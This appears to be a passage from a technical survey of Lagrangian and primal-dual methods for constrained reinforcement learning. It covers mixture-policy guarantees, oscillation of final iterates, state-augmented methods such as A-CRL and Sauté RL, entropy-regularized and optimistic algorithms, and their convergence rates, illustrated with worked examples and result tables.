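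All these rates for averages apply to a mixture policy. The algorithm stores its iterates, and before each episode the user draws one at random and follows it to the end. The expected return and cost of this procedure equal the averages in the theorems. Lu and colleagues stress that the constraint then holds only in expectation over the draw. If a user draws one policy and keeps it for every episode, that policy may violate the constraint.

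Other ways of averaging can give different results. Suppose the two stored policies in the two-step task are "always continue" and "always stop". Drawing one at random for each episode earns 0.5 on average, while redrawing before every step or averaging the action probabilities earns 0.25. Averaging the weights of two neural networks has no guarantee.

Li and colleagues avoid the draw by averaging the iterates' visit frequencies, with more weight on later iterates, and converting the average into a single policy. This requires every iterate's visit frequency in every state, which is available only in small problems. Storing the iterates is often easier. A policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes up a few dozen kilobytes, so 500 copies take up a few tens of megabytes, but 500 copies of a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each take up a terabyte.

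### How violations cancel

A small average violation is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. As long as the multiplier never reaches zero or a cap, the plain update makes it the running sum of past violations, so

average violation = (λ_T − λ₀)/(η_λT).

If the multiplier reaches zero, the right-hand side is an upper bound. So if η_λ is constant and the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation shrinks like 1/T, even if the cost swings widely. With η_λ = 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at 0 and ends near 1, the average violation is about 0.01 after 1,000 updates.

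When g is summed over episodes, an episode below the limit compensates for one above it. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) call this "cancellation of errors", a term from earlier work by Efroni and co-authors. To rule it out, they sum max(0, g) instead, as Stooke and colleagues did to score safety during training.

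The two-action example shows the difference. Each row below has the best possible average return, 0.4, and an average cost equal to the limit of 0.4.

| Policy during training | Average of g | Average of max(0, g) | Share of updates at least 0.1 over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at p = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Swinging smoothly between 0.2 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.064 | 33% |
| At p = 1 for 40% of updates, otherwise at p = 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 40% |

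Dual descent eventually produces the mixture in the last row, because the multiplier rises by 0.06 at p = 1 and falls by 0.04 at p = 0. The mixture is optimal even though none of its policies has a cost close to the limit, and more training does not change any of these numbers.

Ding et al. and Liu et al. both show that a slightly stricter limit can bring the average violation to zero, but the iterates still oscillate, and individual iterates can break the original limit. Ding, Zhang et al. (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, criticize average and mixture guarantees for hiding oscillation and overshoot.

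Some constraints, such as a limit on a data centre's mean power use, only need to hold on average. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the system keeps adapting while it operates, its long-run average meets every limit with probability 1, even if no single iterate is close to optimal. This guarantee is inadequate for a robot working near people, because it could hit them in some episodes, be overcautious in others, and still meet the limit on average.

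A bound on the sum of max(0, g) gives much stronger protection. If this sum grows like √K over K episodes, then at most about √K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For ε = 0.1, that is 10% of 10,000 episodes or 1% of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Müller and colleagues achieve such a bound with an augmented Lagrangian for small problems with fixed-length episodes. Their algorithm must be given a policy strictly within the limits, such as driving very slowly on a race track, and it first runs that policy for many episodes to learn how the environment behaves.

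## Why the final policy can break the constraint, and policies that take the multiplier as input

Most users deploy the last policy from training and not a mixture. In the two-action example, this fails if the algorithm maximizes the Lagrangian exactly before each multiplier update. The best policy is then always A while λ is below 1 and always B while λ is above 1. With η_λ = 0.1, a run that has reached λ = 0.99 repeats this cycle:

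| Update | λ | Policy | Cost and return | Change of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | always A | 1 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 1.05 | always B | 0 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.01 | always B | 0 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.97 | always A | 1 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 1.03 | always B | 0 | −0.04 |

A appears in two of every five updates in the cycle, which gives the optimal mixture from the previous section, with an average cost of exactly 0.4. But a run that stops at a random update has a 40% chance of ending with a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.6, and a 60% chance of ending with one that earns no reward.

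A smaller step size doesn't help. At η_λ = 0.001 the multiplier stays within 0.001 of its correct value, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes. The policy is optimal for the current multiplier at every update, unlike in the oscillation that occurs with small gradient steps, where the policy lags behind the multiplier.

### Ties at the optimal multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing the policies that solve the constrained problem with those that maximize the Lagrangian at λ*. By the saddle-point property, every solution also maximizes this Lagrangian. But a policy that maximizes it may break the constraint or earn less reward than a solution does.

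If only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, it must be the solution to the constrained problem, and the training iterates approach it as the multiplier converges. But if only a random policy solves the constrained problem, at least one deterministic policy must tie with it at λ*, because maximizing the Lagrangian for a fixed λ is an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic solution.

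The two-action example has such a tie at λ = 1, and *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example. Adding a suitable regularization term removes the tie.

The optimal policy often needs very little randomness. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a 1996 theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with one constraint, a fixed starting state and the same discount factor for reward and cost. In such problems, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a related result for long-run averages in its own problem. If the constraints that are active at the optimum span r dimensions, some mixture of at most r + 1 deterministic policies is optimal.

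A large task may therefore have a tie in only one decision. That decision can still determine most of the cost, for example if a robot chooses between a short route through a hazard and a long route around it.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀.

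One optimal policy is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every state. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place. No policy can do better, because the two requirements leave at most a third of the time for R₀.

The Lagrangian gives the agent a reward of 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂, apart from a constant. Each choice of weights leads to one of four outcomes:

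- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ every second step. R₁ and R₂ share the other half of the time, so at least one of them gets no more than a quarter.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in the region with that weight, and R₀ gets no lasting share of its time. This is also true if the two weights are equal.
- If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent spends no lasting share of its time in the region with the lower weight.
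- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same and all policies tie.

The solution maximizes the Lagrangian only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, where all policies tie and so every other policy maximizes it too. The duality gap is still zero, because the dual function at that point equals 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is the best feasible return.

The agent could also solve the task without randomness by repeating the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. But this requires memory, since the right action in R₁ depends on whether the agent has just arrived.

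### Training one policy for all multipliers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multiplier as that memory. Their method, state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning (A-CRL), trains one policy π(a|s, λ) that takes the state and the multiplier as inputs. Return and cost are now long-run averages per step, and d limits the average cost.

Training has three steps:

1. Draw states and multipliers from the range that the agent may encounter.
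2. Give the agent the reward R − λ(C − d), with the drawn multiplier.
3. Use any reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize this reward for all the drawn multipliers.

The algorithm doesn't update the multiplier according to cost during training. That happens only during deployment, when the network's weights no longer change:

1. Set λ to 0.
2. Follow π(a|s, λ) for T₀ steps with λ fixed.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(average cost of these steps − d)).
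4. Return to step 2 and continue for as long as the system operates.

In the two-action example, the network would learn to choose A when λ is below 1 and B when it is above 1, so the deployed system would keep switching between them in the cycle shown in the table. The multiplier can serve as memory because it is a running sum of past violations, and a large enough sum triggers a switch to a more cautious policy.

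On the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran A-CRL for 1,000 periods of T₀ = 10 steps with η_λ = 0.5. In the last 20 periods, the probability of staying in R₁ jumped between 0 and 1. The agent never spent exactly a third of any of these periods in R₁, but it spent a third of the whole run there.

An ordinary primal-dual method could also keep running during deployment, but it would have to relearn the policy after every switch. In a run of 400,000 periods on the same problem, λ₁ rose above 1 at about period 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about period 390,000. Meanwhile, the multiplier grew larger than under A-CRL, so the temporary violations were larger too. A-CRL avoids this delay because its network has already learned both policies.

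### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem for A-CRL concerns a single trajectory that never ends. With probability 1, its long-run average cost is at most d. Its expected long-run average reward is at least

J* − η_λB²/2,

where J* is the best feasible average reward and B bounds the difference between the cost of any single step and the limit. In the two-action example B is 0.6, so at η_λ = 0.1 the average reward is at least 0.4 − 0.018 = 0.382.

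To prove the reward bound, let g_k be the violation measured in period k. As in the proof for NPG-PD, summing the changes in the squared multiplier shows that the long-run average of −λ_kg_k is at most η_λB²/2. Each policy maximizes the Lagrangian for its multiplier, so its expected reward minus λ_kg_k is at least J*, and averaging over periods gives the bound.

Feasibility again follows from the running sum, because the average violation cannot stay above zero if the multiplier stays bounded. The proof uses the Slater condition to show that the multiplier stays bounded with high probability despite noisy updates.

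The published definition of B is too small when there are several constraints, because it bounds each constraint's difference separately, while the proof requires a bound on the length of the vector of differences. With m constraints, the loss in reward can be up to m times the stated amount.

Besides the Slater condition and bounded costs, the theorem assumes that the average over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. This is rarely true just after a policy switch, because the agent starts in the state where the previous policy left it. A second version of the theorem allows a small bias if T₀ is large enough, but it adds a further loss in reward and requires a stronger condition on the dual function. A larger T₀ also makes the agent follow each infeasible policy for longer.

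The larger experiment used a 10 × 10 square with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively. Training took a million policy-gradient iterations with episodes of 20 steps. When one multiplier was set to 5 and the others to zero, the trained policy moved the agent towards that multiplier's region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers after every step with η_λ = 0.01. Every run met all four requirements, and the average time in each region was well above its minimum.

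This is good evidence that the switching works with a learned policy, especially since updating after every step departs from the unbiasedness assumption. But the experiment had no reward besides the four requirements, so it didn't test whether the method comes close to the best feasible return.

### Violations in the short run

Because deployment starts at λ = 0, the agent first behaves as if there were no limit. In the two-action example with η_λ = 0.1, it chooses A in the first 17 episodes and exceeds the limit by a total of 10.2. The later cycle keeps the average cost at 0.4 but doesn't make up for this excess, which only shrinks when averaged over more episodes.

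Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, try to shorten this initial infeasible phase. They set the transmission power of many users in a wireless network, where every user needs a minimum average data rate and the users' signals interfere with each other. A small η_λ brings the long-run average closer to the optimum but prolongs the infeasible phase. They therefore train a second neural network to predict good initial multipliers from the layout of the wireless network, using average multipliers from simulated deployments as training targets.

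Uslu and colleagues also change which multipliers the policy trains on. Earlier versions drew them uniformly from a fixed range. With one multiplier per user, most combinations drawn this way never occur in practice, and training may include few of those that do. Uslu and colleagues instead periodically simulate deployment during training and draw multipliers from these simulations. Training on realistic multipliers matters because the guarantee weakens as the policy's decisions move away from those that exactly maximize the Lagrangian. They report faster convergence to near-optimal, feasible operation than with earlier state-augmented methods.

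The paper also proves that the multiplier is exponentially unlikely to move far from good values. But the proof requires a dual function that curves upward outside a neighbourhood of its minimum, so it doesn't cover the two-action example, where the dual function consists of two straight lines. The result also bounds the dual function's distance from its minimum, not the cost of any single policy.

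That cost can stay above the limit even when the multipliers have settled. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) explains that interference can prevent any single power setting from giving all users their required rates, but alternating between settings can provide those rates on average. Uslu, Hadou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Signal Diffusion Models for Wireless Resource Allocation*, observed this in an example network with 400 transmitter–receiver pairs. Even late in the run, each setting left at least 20% of the receivers below their minimum rate, although the rates averaged over many settings nearly met every requirement.

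They then trained a diffusion model to imitate the last 200 settings of each run. During deployment, the model generates new settings directly, so the system needs neither multiplier updates nor an initial phase at λ = 0. The system still has to alternate between the generated settings, and the guarantee still applies to averages.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies A-CRL to electricity demand, where brief peaks are acceptable if the long-run average stays under the grid's capacity. Each of up to 1,000 agents follows a policy that depends on its own state and a multiplier, and neighbouring agents exchange multipliers until they roughly agree. The resulting cost was within 0.2% of a centrally controlled system's. Without the exchange, the agents met the capacity limit only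 by postponing demand indefinitely. The method requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, which rules out applications such as road traffic.

### Adapting the multiplier between episodes

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, adapts a multiplier over a much shorter deployment. Its policy is a transformer that adjusts to an unfamiliar task by reading the history of its own actions, rewards and costs, without changing its weights. The baseline, Safe AD, also receives the remaining cost budget as an input. The paper's method, A-Lag, adds an output that predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action, and reweights the trained policy accordingly:

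π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a)).

The multiplier λ starts at 0 and changes after each episode in proportion to the difference between that episode's cost and the budget. Unlike A-CRL, A-Lag doesn't train the policy for different multipliers.

The reweighted policy also changes smoothly with λ. If the trained policy in the two-action example chose A half the time, a multiplier of about 0.41 would lower this to 40%. A single multiplier can therefore produce the random policy that exact maximization never selects. More generally, for a fixed history, the expected predicted cost falls as λ increases, at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across actions, so a higher multiplier never raises it. The actual cost of an episode can still rise, because different actions lead to different histories and the model predicts only one step ahead, so the paper does not guarantee that A-Lag stays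 within its budget.

The tests of A-Lag used a grid world, two navigation tasks and two simulated running robots with hidden speed limits. Deployments lasted 50 episodes in the grid world, 20 in navigation and 10 for the running robots. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD on all five tasks, but a lower final return on four. The return was 5% to 7% lower on three of those four and about 18% lower for the four-legged Ant robot.

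| | Ant: share of episodes over budget | Ant: average excess per episode | HalfCheetah: share of episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AD | 35.6% | about 2.2 | 12.3% |
| A-Lag | 18.4% | about 2.2 | 15.8% |

On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often, but by about twice as much each time. Much of this drop in frequency did not come from the multiplier. With λ held at 0, the same model went over budget in 21.0% of episodes, with an average excess of only 1.56. Across all five tasks, adapting λ lowered the share of episodes over budget compared with λ = 0, although on Ant it raised the average cost. So the multiplier helps within a few episodes but doesn't keep each episode within the budget.

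### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Limiting the cost of every episode requires a different input. Sauté RL, by Sootla and colleagues, gives the policy both the state and the remaining cost budget z, which starts at d. In the undiscounted version used in their experiments, z falls with every cost. Once z is negative, a large fixed penalty replaces the reward for the rest of the episode, since costs are never negative and z therefore cannot rise again.

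With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected loss stays within the budget in every episode with probability 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that the constraint holds "with probability 1", but only for the average over an infinite trajectory. In the two-action example, choosing A once has a cost of 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.4. Sauté RL would therefore always choose B and earn no reward, while A-CRL would earn about 0.4 on average and exceed the budget in 40% of episodes.

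Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget measures risk during an episode more directly than a multiplier does. On a double-pendulum task, the Lagrangian baseline met the limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so the cost varied widely between episodes. Their method, Sauté RL, avoided this. It can also train one policy for many limits. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked for budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

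In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate. A few episodes on Safety Gym tasks still exceeded the limit. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outliers than a penalty of 100, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Sauté RL also doesn't prevent violations during training.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show how the size of the penalty determines the guarantee. Their policy sees the cost accumulated so far, and an episode that exceeds the limit d loses λ times its total cost, with λ fixed. Let J_free be the best return without a constraint and J_safe the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit. The optimal policy for the penalized problem scores at least J_safe, and its return is at most J_free, so its expected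 penalty is at most J_free − J_safe. Every violating episode loses at least λd. The probability of a violation is therefore at most α if

λ ≥ (J_free − J_safe)/(αd).

For example, if the two returns are 100 and 80 and the limit is 25, a penalty weight of 16 keeps the probability of a violation to at most 5%. An infinite weight rules out violations, and a different finite weight guarantees that the expected cost meets the limit.

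*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses accumulated cost to enforce a long-run average instead. The state includes the total violation so far, z, and the penalty for further violation is roughly proportional to z, up to a maximum. The total violation thus acts as the multiplier, except that it can go below zero, which lets the agent save unused budget for later. The reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state, whereas updating a separate multiplier changes the reward that the algorithm maximizes. For small problems with a known Slater margin, the paper proves that the lost reward and the total violation over T steps both grow no faster than √T with high probability, ignoring logarithms. The average violation therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, but steps under the limit can still offset steps above it.

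## Algorithms whose final policy is proved to converge

State augmentation gives the policy an extra input. Other methods keep an ordinary policy π(a|s) and use regularization or optimism to make training converge to a single policy that nearly satisfies the constraint. Regularization adds terms to the Lagrangian so that only one policy is best for each multiplier value. Optimism corrects each step using the latest change in the gradient, without changing the Lagrangian.

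### Entropy makes the best policy unique

The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log|A|, if all |A| actions are equally likely. The regularized Lagrangian adds the expected discounted entropy H(π) with a weight τ:

L_τ(π, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d) + τH(π).

SAC's reward for randomness is a term of this kind. In the two-action example, the derivative of L_τ with respect to p is 1 − λ − τ log(p/(1 − p)). Setting it to zero gives the best policy for a fixed multiplier,

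p = σ((1 − λ)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function.

Without entropy, the best policy jumps from always choosing A to always choosing B at λ = 1. With τ = 0.1, the probability p of choosing A falls smoothly from 0.73 at λ = 0.9 to 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.27 at λ = 1.1. It meets the constraint's limit of 0.4 at λ = 1 + 0.405τ, or about 1.04. Entropy removes the kink in the dual function, so an algorithm that finds the right multiplier also finds the right policy.

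The entropy term generally lowers the return. Let π_τ be the feasible policy with the highest value of J_R + τH. That value is at least J*, because the optimal policy is feasible and its entropy is not negative. The return of π_τ is therefore below J* by at most τH(π_τ), which is at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 139τ. In the two-action example, no return is lost because p = 0.4 is still the best feasible policy.

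### A quadratic term in the multiplier

Many of these methods also add (τ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, which the multiplier minimizes. The plain multiplier update then becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − η_λτ)λ + η_λ(J_C − d)).

The factor 1 − η_λτ reduces the weight of old violations, which damps the oscillation. But a positive multiplier stops changing only when J_C − d = τλ, so the constraint is still violated at convergence. The PID variant that replaced the running sum with a weighted average had the same defect. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1 for both terms, training settles at λ = 1 and p = 0.5, which violates the constraint by 0.1. With τ = 0.01, the violation is about 0.01.

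The violation arises because the quadratic term (τ/2)λ² turns the constraint into a pure quadratic penalty, which never fully enforces a limit. For a fixed policy with violation g > 0, the multiplier that minimizes −λg + (τ/2)λ² is g/τ. Substituting it gives −g²/(2τ), which is a quadratic penalty with ρ = 1/τ.

A stricter limit during training can compensate. At τ = 0.1, a limit of 0.296 would bring p to 0.4. Ding and colleagues, whose 2023 paper criticized guarantees for averages, prove that for a small enough target error, tightening the limit by some margin makes the final policy feasible and nearly optimal. The right margin depends on the final multiplier, which the user doesn't know in advance.

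### RPG-PD

The first algorithm in that paper, regularized policy gradient primal-dual (RPG-PD), uses both terms and a single step size η. Let Q_τ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of R − λC after taking action a in state s, plus τ times the discounted entropy in later states. The updates are

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1 − ητ) · exp(ηQ_τ(s, a))

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d))).

The exponent 1 − ητ makes the old probabilities more equal. RPG-PD also keeps every action's probability above a small floor, because the proof requires log π to stay bounded. With the floor, the policy update requires solving a small optimization problem in each state.

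The proof measures the distance to the regularized solution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the policy and the squared difference for the multiplier. This distance shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per update until it reaches a level proportional to η/τ, so the step size η must be small compared to τ. In the two-action example with η = τ = 0.1, a small oscillation halves about every 79 updates. At τ = 0.01 the constraint violation is smaller, but small oscillations grow when η = 0.1 and die out only if η is below about 0.083.

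To bring the return shortfall and the violation below ε, Ding and colleagues choose τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴. The distance then shrinks at a rate proportional to ε⁶, so training needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the number of updates by 64, compared with 4 for the average policy of NPG-PD. As with NPG-PD, the bound does not depend on the number of states.

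### Optimistic steps and OPG-PD

An optimistic method replaces the current gradient F_k by

2F_k − F_(k−1) = F_k + (F_k − F_(k−1)).

It assumes the gradient will change in the next step as it did in the last one. For the multiplier, this is the "optimistic" form of PI control described earlier, with equal proportional and integral gains. The policy step now gets the same correction.

In the two-action example with both step sizes at 0.1, the oscillation grows by 0.5% per step under plain simultaneous updates. Optimistic updates to both p and λ shrink it by 0.5% per step, halving it in about 137 steps. They converge to p = 0.4 and λ = 1 because the optimistic correction vanishes once p and λ stop changing, so they avoid the constraint violation that the quadratic term causes.

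Optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD), the second algorithm by Ding and colleagues, takes each step twice. From stored values π̂ and λ̂, it first takes a trial step using the previous gradients. It then returns to π̂ and λ̂ and takes the real step using the gradients measured at the trial point:

π_t = P(π̂_t + ηQ_(t−1)), λ_t = P(λ̂_t + ηg_(t−1))

π̂_(t+1) = P(π̂_t + ηQ_t), λ̂_(t+1) = P(λ̂_t + ηg_t).

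Here Q_t is the action-value function for the reward R − λ_tC under π_t, g_t is the constraint violation of π_t, and P projects policies onto valid probabilities and multipliers onto the range from 0 to λ_max. When no bound is active, the trial points follow the optimistic formula exactly.

The distance from the stored values to the set of solutions shrinks geometrically, by a factor of 1/(1 + C) per update, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) updates. The theorem assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state and that all optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies.

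The constant C can be extremely small. It depends on the problem in ways that are hard to compute, and it is at most proportional to the square of the step size. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the theorem applies only to step sizes of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, the algorithm converged with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and it converged fastest with 0.2.

They also compared four methods at a step size of 0.1. NPG-PD oscillated and ended with a policy that broke the limit. RPG-PD's oscillation died out, OPG-PD hardly oscillated, and both ended with feasible policies, with OPG-PD earning slightly more. PID control was equally steady but ended with a much lower return, although one small problem is little evidence of how it would do with other gains.

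### ReLOAD

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) applies optimism to deep reinforcement learning. It proves that the final iterate converges if the algorithm updates visit frequencies directly. The paper's convergence rate does not apply to this case because it requires strong curvature, and the Lagrangian is linear in both the visit frequencies and the multiplier. The version that updates a policy has no convergence proof.

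They also prove that making only one side optimistic does not always give convergence. In their counterexample, which has the same equations as the two-action problem near that problem's solution, the oscillation grows. But at η = 0.1 it grows by only 0.005% per step, so it takes about 14,000 steps to double. If the multiplier's correction is twice as large, the oscillation shrinks by about 0.5% per step, even with a plain policy step. The counterexample therefore doesn't rule out PI control with a larger proportional gain.

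With a neural policy, the previous gradient comes from a different batch, so subtracting it mixes a change in the policy with a change in the data. ReLOAD stores the previous value network and applies both networks to the current batch, which gives 2q_k(s, a) − q_(k−1)(s, a) for the same states and actions. It also limits how far the policy can move per update. The stored network matters most on large problems. On a task where a robot arm has to reach a target at limited speed, reusing the old gradient gave a score of 22, compared with 938 for ReLOAD.

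In one test, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling balls but could spend only limited time on the left side. An agent trained with the ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated between lingering on the left and ignoring the balls that fell there. An agent trained with ReLOAD learned to wait on the right and move left at the last moment.

Moskovitz and colleagues then chose five robot tasks on which standard agents oscillate and trained each method with eight random seeds. The table gives the average task reward and, in brackets, the average excess over the limit.

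| Task and limited quantity | Plain Lagrangian | PID control | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 361 (6) | 463 (49) | 592 (39) |
| Reacher, speed | 450 (117) | 440 (98) | 962 (210) |
| Walker, speed | 441 (151) | 544 (150) | 569 (153) |
| Quadruped, torque | 567 (558) | 655 (603) | 768 (615) |
| Humanoid, height | 686 (577) | 538 (484) | 650 (521) |

Each agent's score was its reward minus a weight times its excess cost, with the weight based on average multipliers from the plain Lagrangian runs. ReLOAD had the highest score on all five tasks, but on four of them its excess cost was larger than the plain method's, so its lead came from higher reward rather than better compliance. On the reaching task the weight was only about 0.11, although ReLOAD would beat the plain method at any weight below about 5.5. On the humanoid task, the difference in score was well within the noise.

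Results on an older set of tasks were also mixed. With the tightest safety settings for a four-legged robot, ReLOAD exceeded the limit by at most about 6. MetaL earned about 50% more reward but exceeded the limit by 253 to 453. With the two easiest settings on the walking task, ReLOAD exceeded the limit by 15 to 36 and MetaL by less than 2.

### Several constraints and unknown environments

The proofs for RPG-PD and OPG-PD cover one constraint. Ding and colleagues consider the extension to several constraints straightforward, but Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call it non-trivial and give a separate proof for any number of constraints in episodes of fixed length. Their proof also removes the floor on action probabilities, so the policy update has a simple formula again.

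Müller and colleagues use this result to learn in an unknown environment. Their algorithm estimates the environment from experience and favours policies that might turn out better than the data so far suggest. They prove that the sum of max(0, g) over K episodes grows more slowly than K, so the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size goes to zero. They consider the algorithm more computationally efficient than the 2023 augmented Lagrangian method, which has a similar guarantee. However, it is slow in theory. According to Lu and colleagues, its final policy needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates even when the environment is known.

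Montenegro and colleagues (2024) regularize only the multiplier. Lu and colleagues give their rate as 1/ε² for policies that store a probability for each action in each state, and 1/ε⁶ for more general policies. They warn that the constants in the 1/ε² rate may be unbounded.

Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) regularize both sides and reach 1/ε⁴ for general policies with one constraint. They assume that the Fisher matrix F, which NPG-PD also uses, never gets close to singular. Lu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for log-linear policies. It fails in the two-action example, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and F = p(1 − p), because F approaches zero as the policy stops randomizing. F is 0.24 at p = 0.4 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99.

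### Dual descent without full coverage

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues returned to dual descent, which solves the policy problem almost completely for each multiplier. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* had already proved a rate of 1/ε² for this approach, using Nesterov acceleration. That proof assumes coverage, meaning that every state is a possible starting state, so it does not apply to a robot that always starts from its charging station.

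The new proof replaces coverage with a bound on how fast the best regularized policy changes with the multiplier. With m constraints, the slope of the regularized dual function changes by at most m/(τ(1 − γ)³) times the change in the multiplier. In the two-action example, the slope is 0.4 − σ((1 − λ)/τ), which changes at most 1/(4τ) times as fast as λ. A smaller τ makes the dual function bend more sharply, so the multiplier's step size must be proportional to τ.

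Without the quadratic term in λ, if the dual value is within Δ of its minimum, the return shortfall is at most of order √(Δ/τ) + τ and the violation is at most of order √(Δ/τ). To make both bounds of order ε, τ must be of order ε and Δ of order ε³. Gradient descent with a step size of order ε needs about 1/(εΔ) = 1/ε⁴ updates to reach that Δ.

Adding (μ/2)λ² with μ of order ε makes the dual function strongly convex. The error in the multiplier then shrinks geometrically at a rate of about the step size times μ, which is of order ε². Even without acceleration, this reduces the number of updates to about 1/ε². The quadratic term also makes errors from earlier policy problems fade instead of accumulating. Each policy problem takes on the order of log(1/ε) natural policy gradient steps.

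In the two-action example, one such step solves the policy problem exactly. If τ, μ and the multiplier's step size are all 0.1 and λ starts at 0, p is within 0.01 of 0.5 after 30 updates and then approaches 0.5 without oscillating.

### From dual descent to a single loop

If the multiplier moves slowly, the policy from the previous round is already nearly right for the next one. Lu and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that takes only K policy steps per multiplier update. Each policy step has the largest size that the theory allows, which removes the old probabilities from the formula:

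new π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_τ(s, a)/τ).

With K = 1, this is nearly RPG-PD with large policy steps and small multiplier steps. The proof bounds how far the policy lags behind the best one for the current multiplier. At K = 1, the lag after each update is at most (1 + γ)/2 times the sum of the previous lag and a term proportional to the last change in the multiplier. A small enough multiplier step keeps the lag small, but the constants are again large. At γ = 0.99 with one constraint, the bound on the lag settles at about four million times the change in the multiplier per update.

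The exponent in the rate comes from this lag's effect on the multiplier. With a multiplier step size β, the lag is of order β and causes an error of order β/τ in the measured dual gradient. The fading memory multiplies that error by about 1/μ, and converting the resulting multiplier error into a policy error adds another factor of 1/τ. With τ and μ of order ε, the policy error is of order β/ε³. Keeping it below ε requires β of order ε⁴, and since the multiplier converges at rate βμ, training takes about 1/ε⁵ updates.

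A good starting policy improves this. Close to the best policy, the policy step squares the error in the log-probabilities, up to a constant, instead of shrinking it by a fixed factor. At γ = 0.99 the constant is 99, so the squaring helps only once all log-probabilities are within about 0.01 of their targets. On the order of log(1/ε) extra policy steps before the first multiplier update are enough to get there. With K policy steps per update, the error is raised to the power 2^K, and the number of updates becomes

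1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K).

The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3. As K grows, it approaches 2, the exponent for full dual descent. At ε = 0.01, increasing K from 1 to 2 reduces the number of multiplier updates by a factor of about 32, ignoring constants, but doubles the work per update.

The extra steps at the start use λ = 0, so they train the policy without regard to the limit, and early policies can violate it by a large margin. The theorem covers only the final policy. The algorithm produces that policy in a separate last stage, where it freezes the multiplier, restarts from the initial policy, and takes about log(1/ε) more policy steps.

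Lu and colleagues extend the result to log-linear policies with d features. They fit the action values on a fixed set of at most d(d + 1)/2 state–action pairs (5,050 when d = 100), chosen so that their features represent those of all other pairs well. The algorithm can choose this set once before training, but it then needs value estimates for pairs that the current policy may never visit, which are much easier to get in a simulator. The features must represent the values to within an error of order ε⁴, compared with ε⁸ for RPG-PD and ε¹⁶ for the May 2026 augmented Lagrangian method.

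### Rates and conditions

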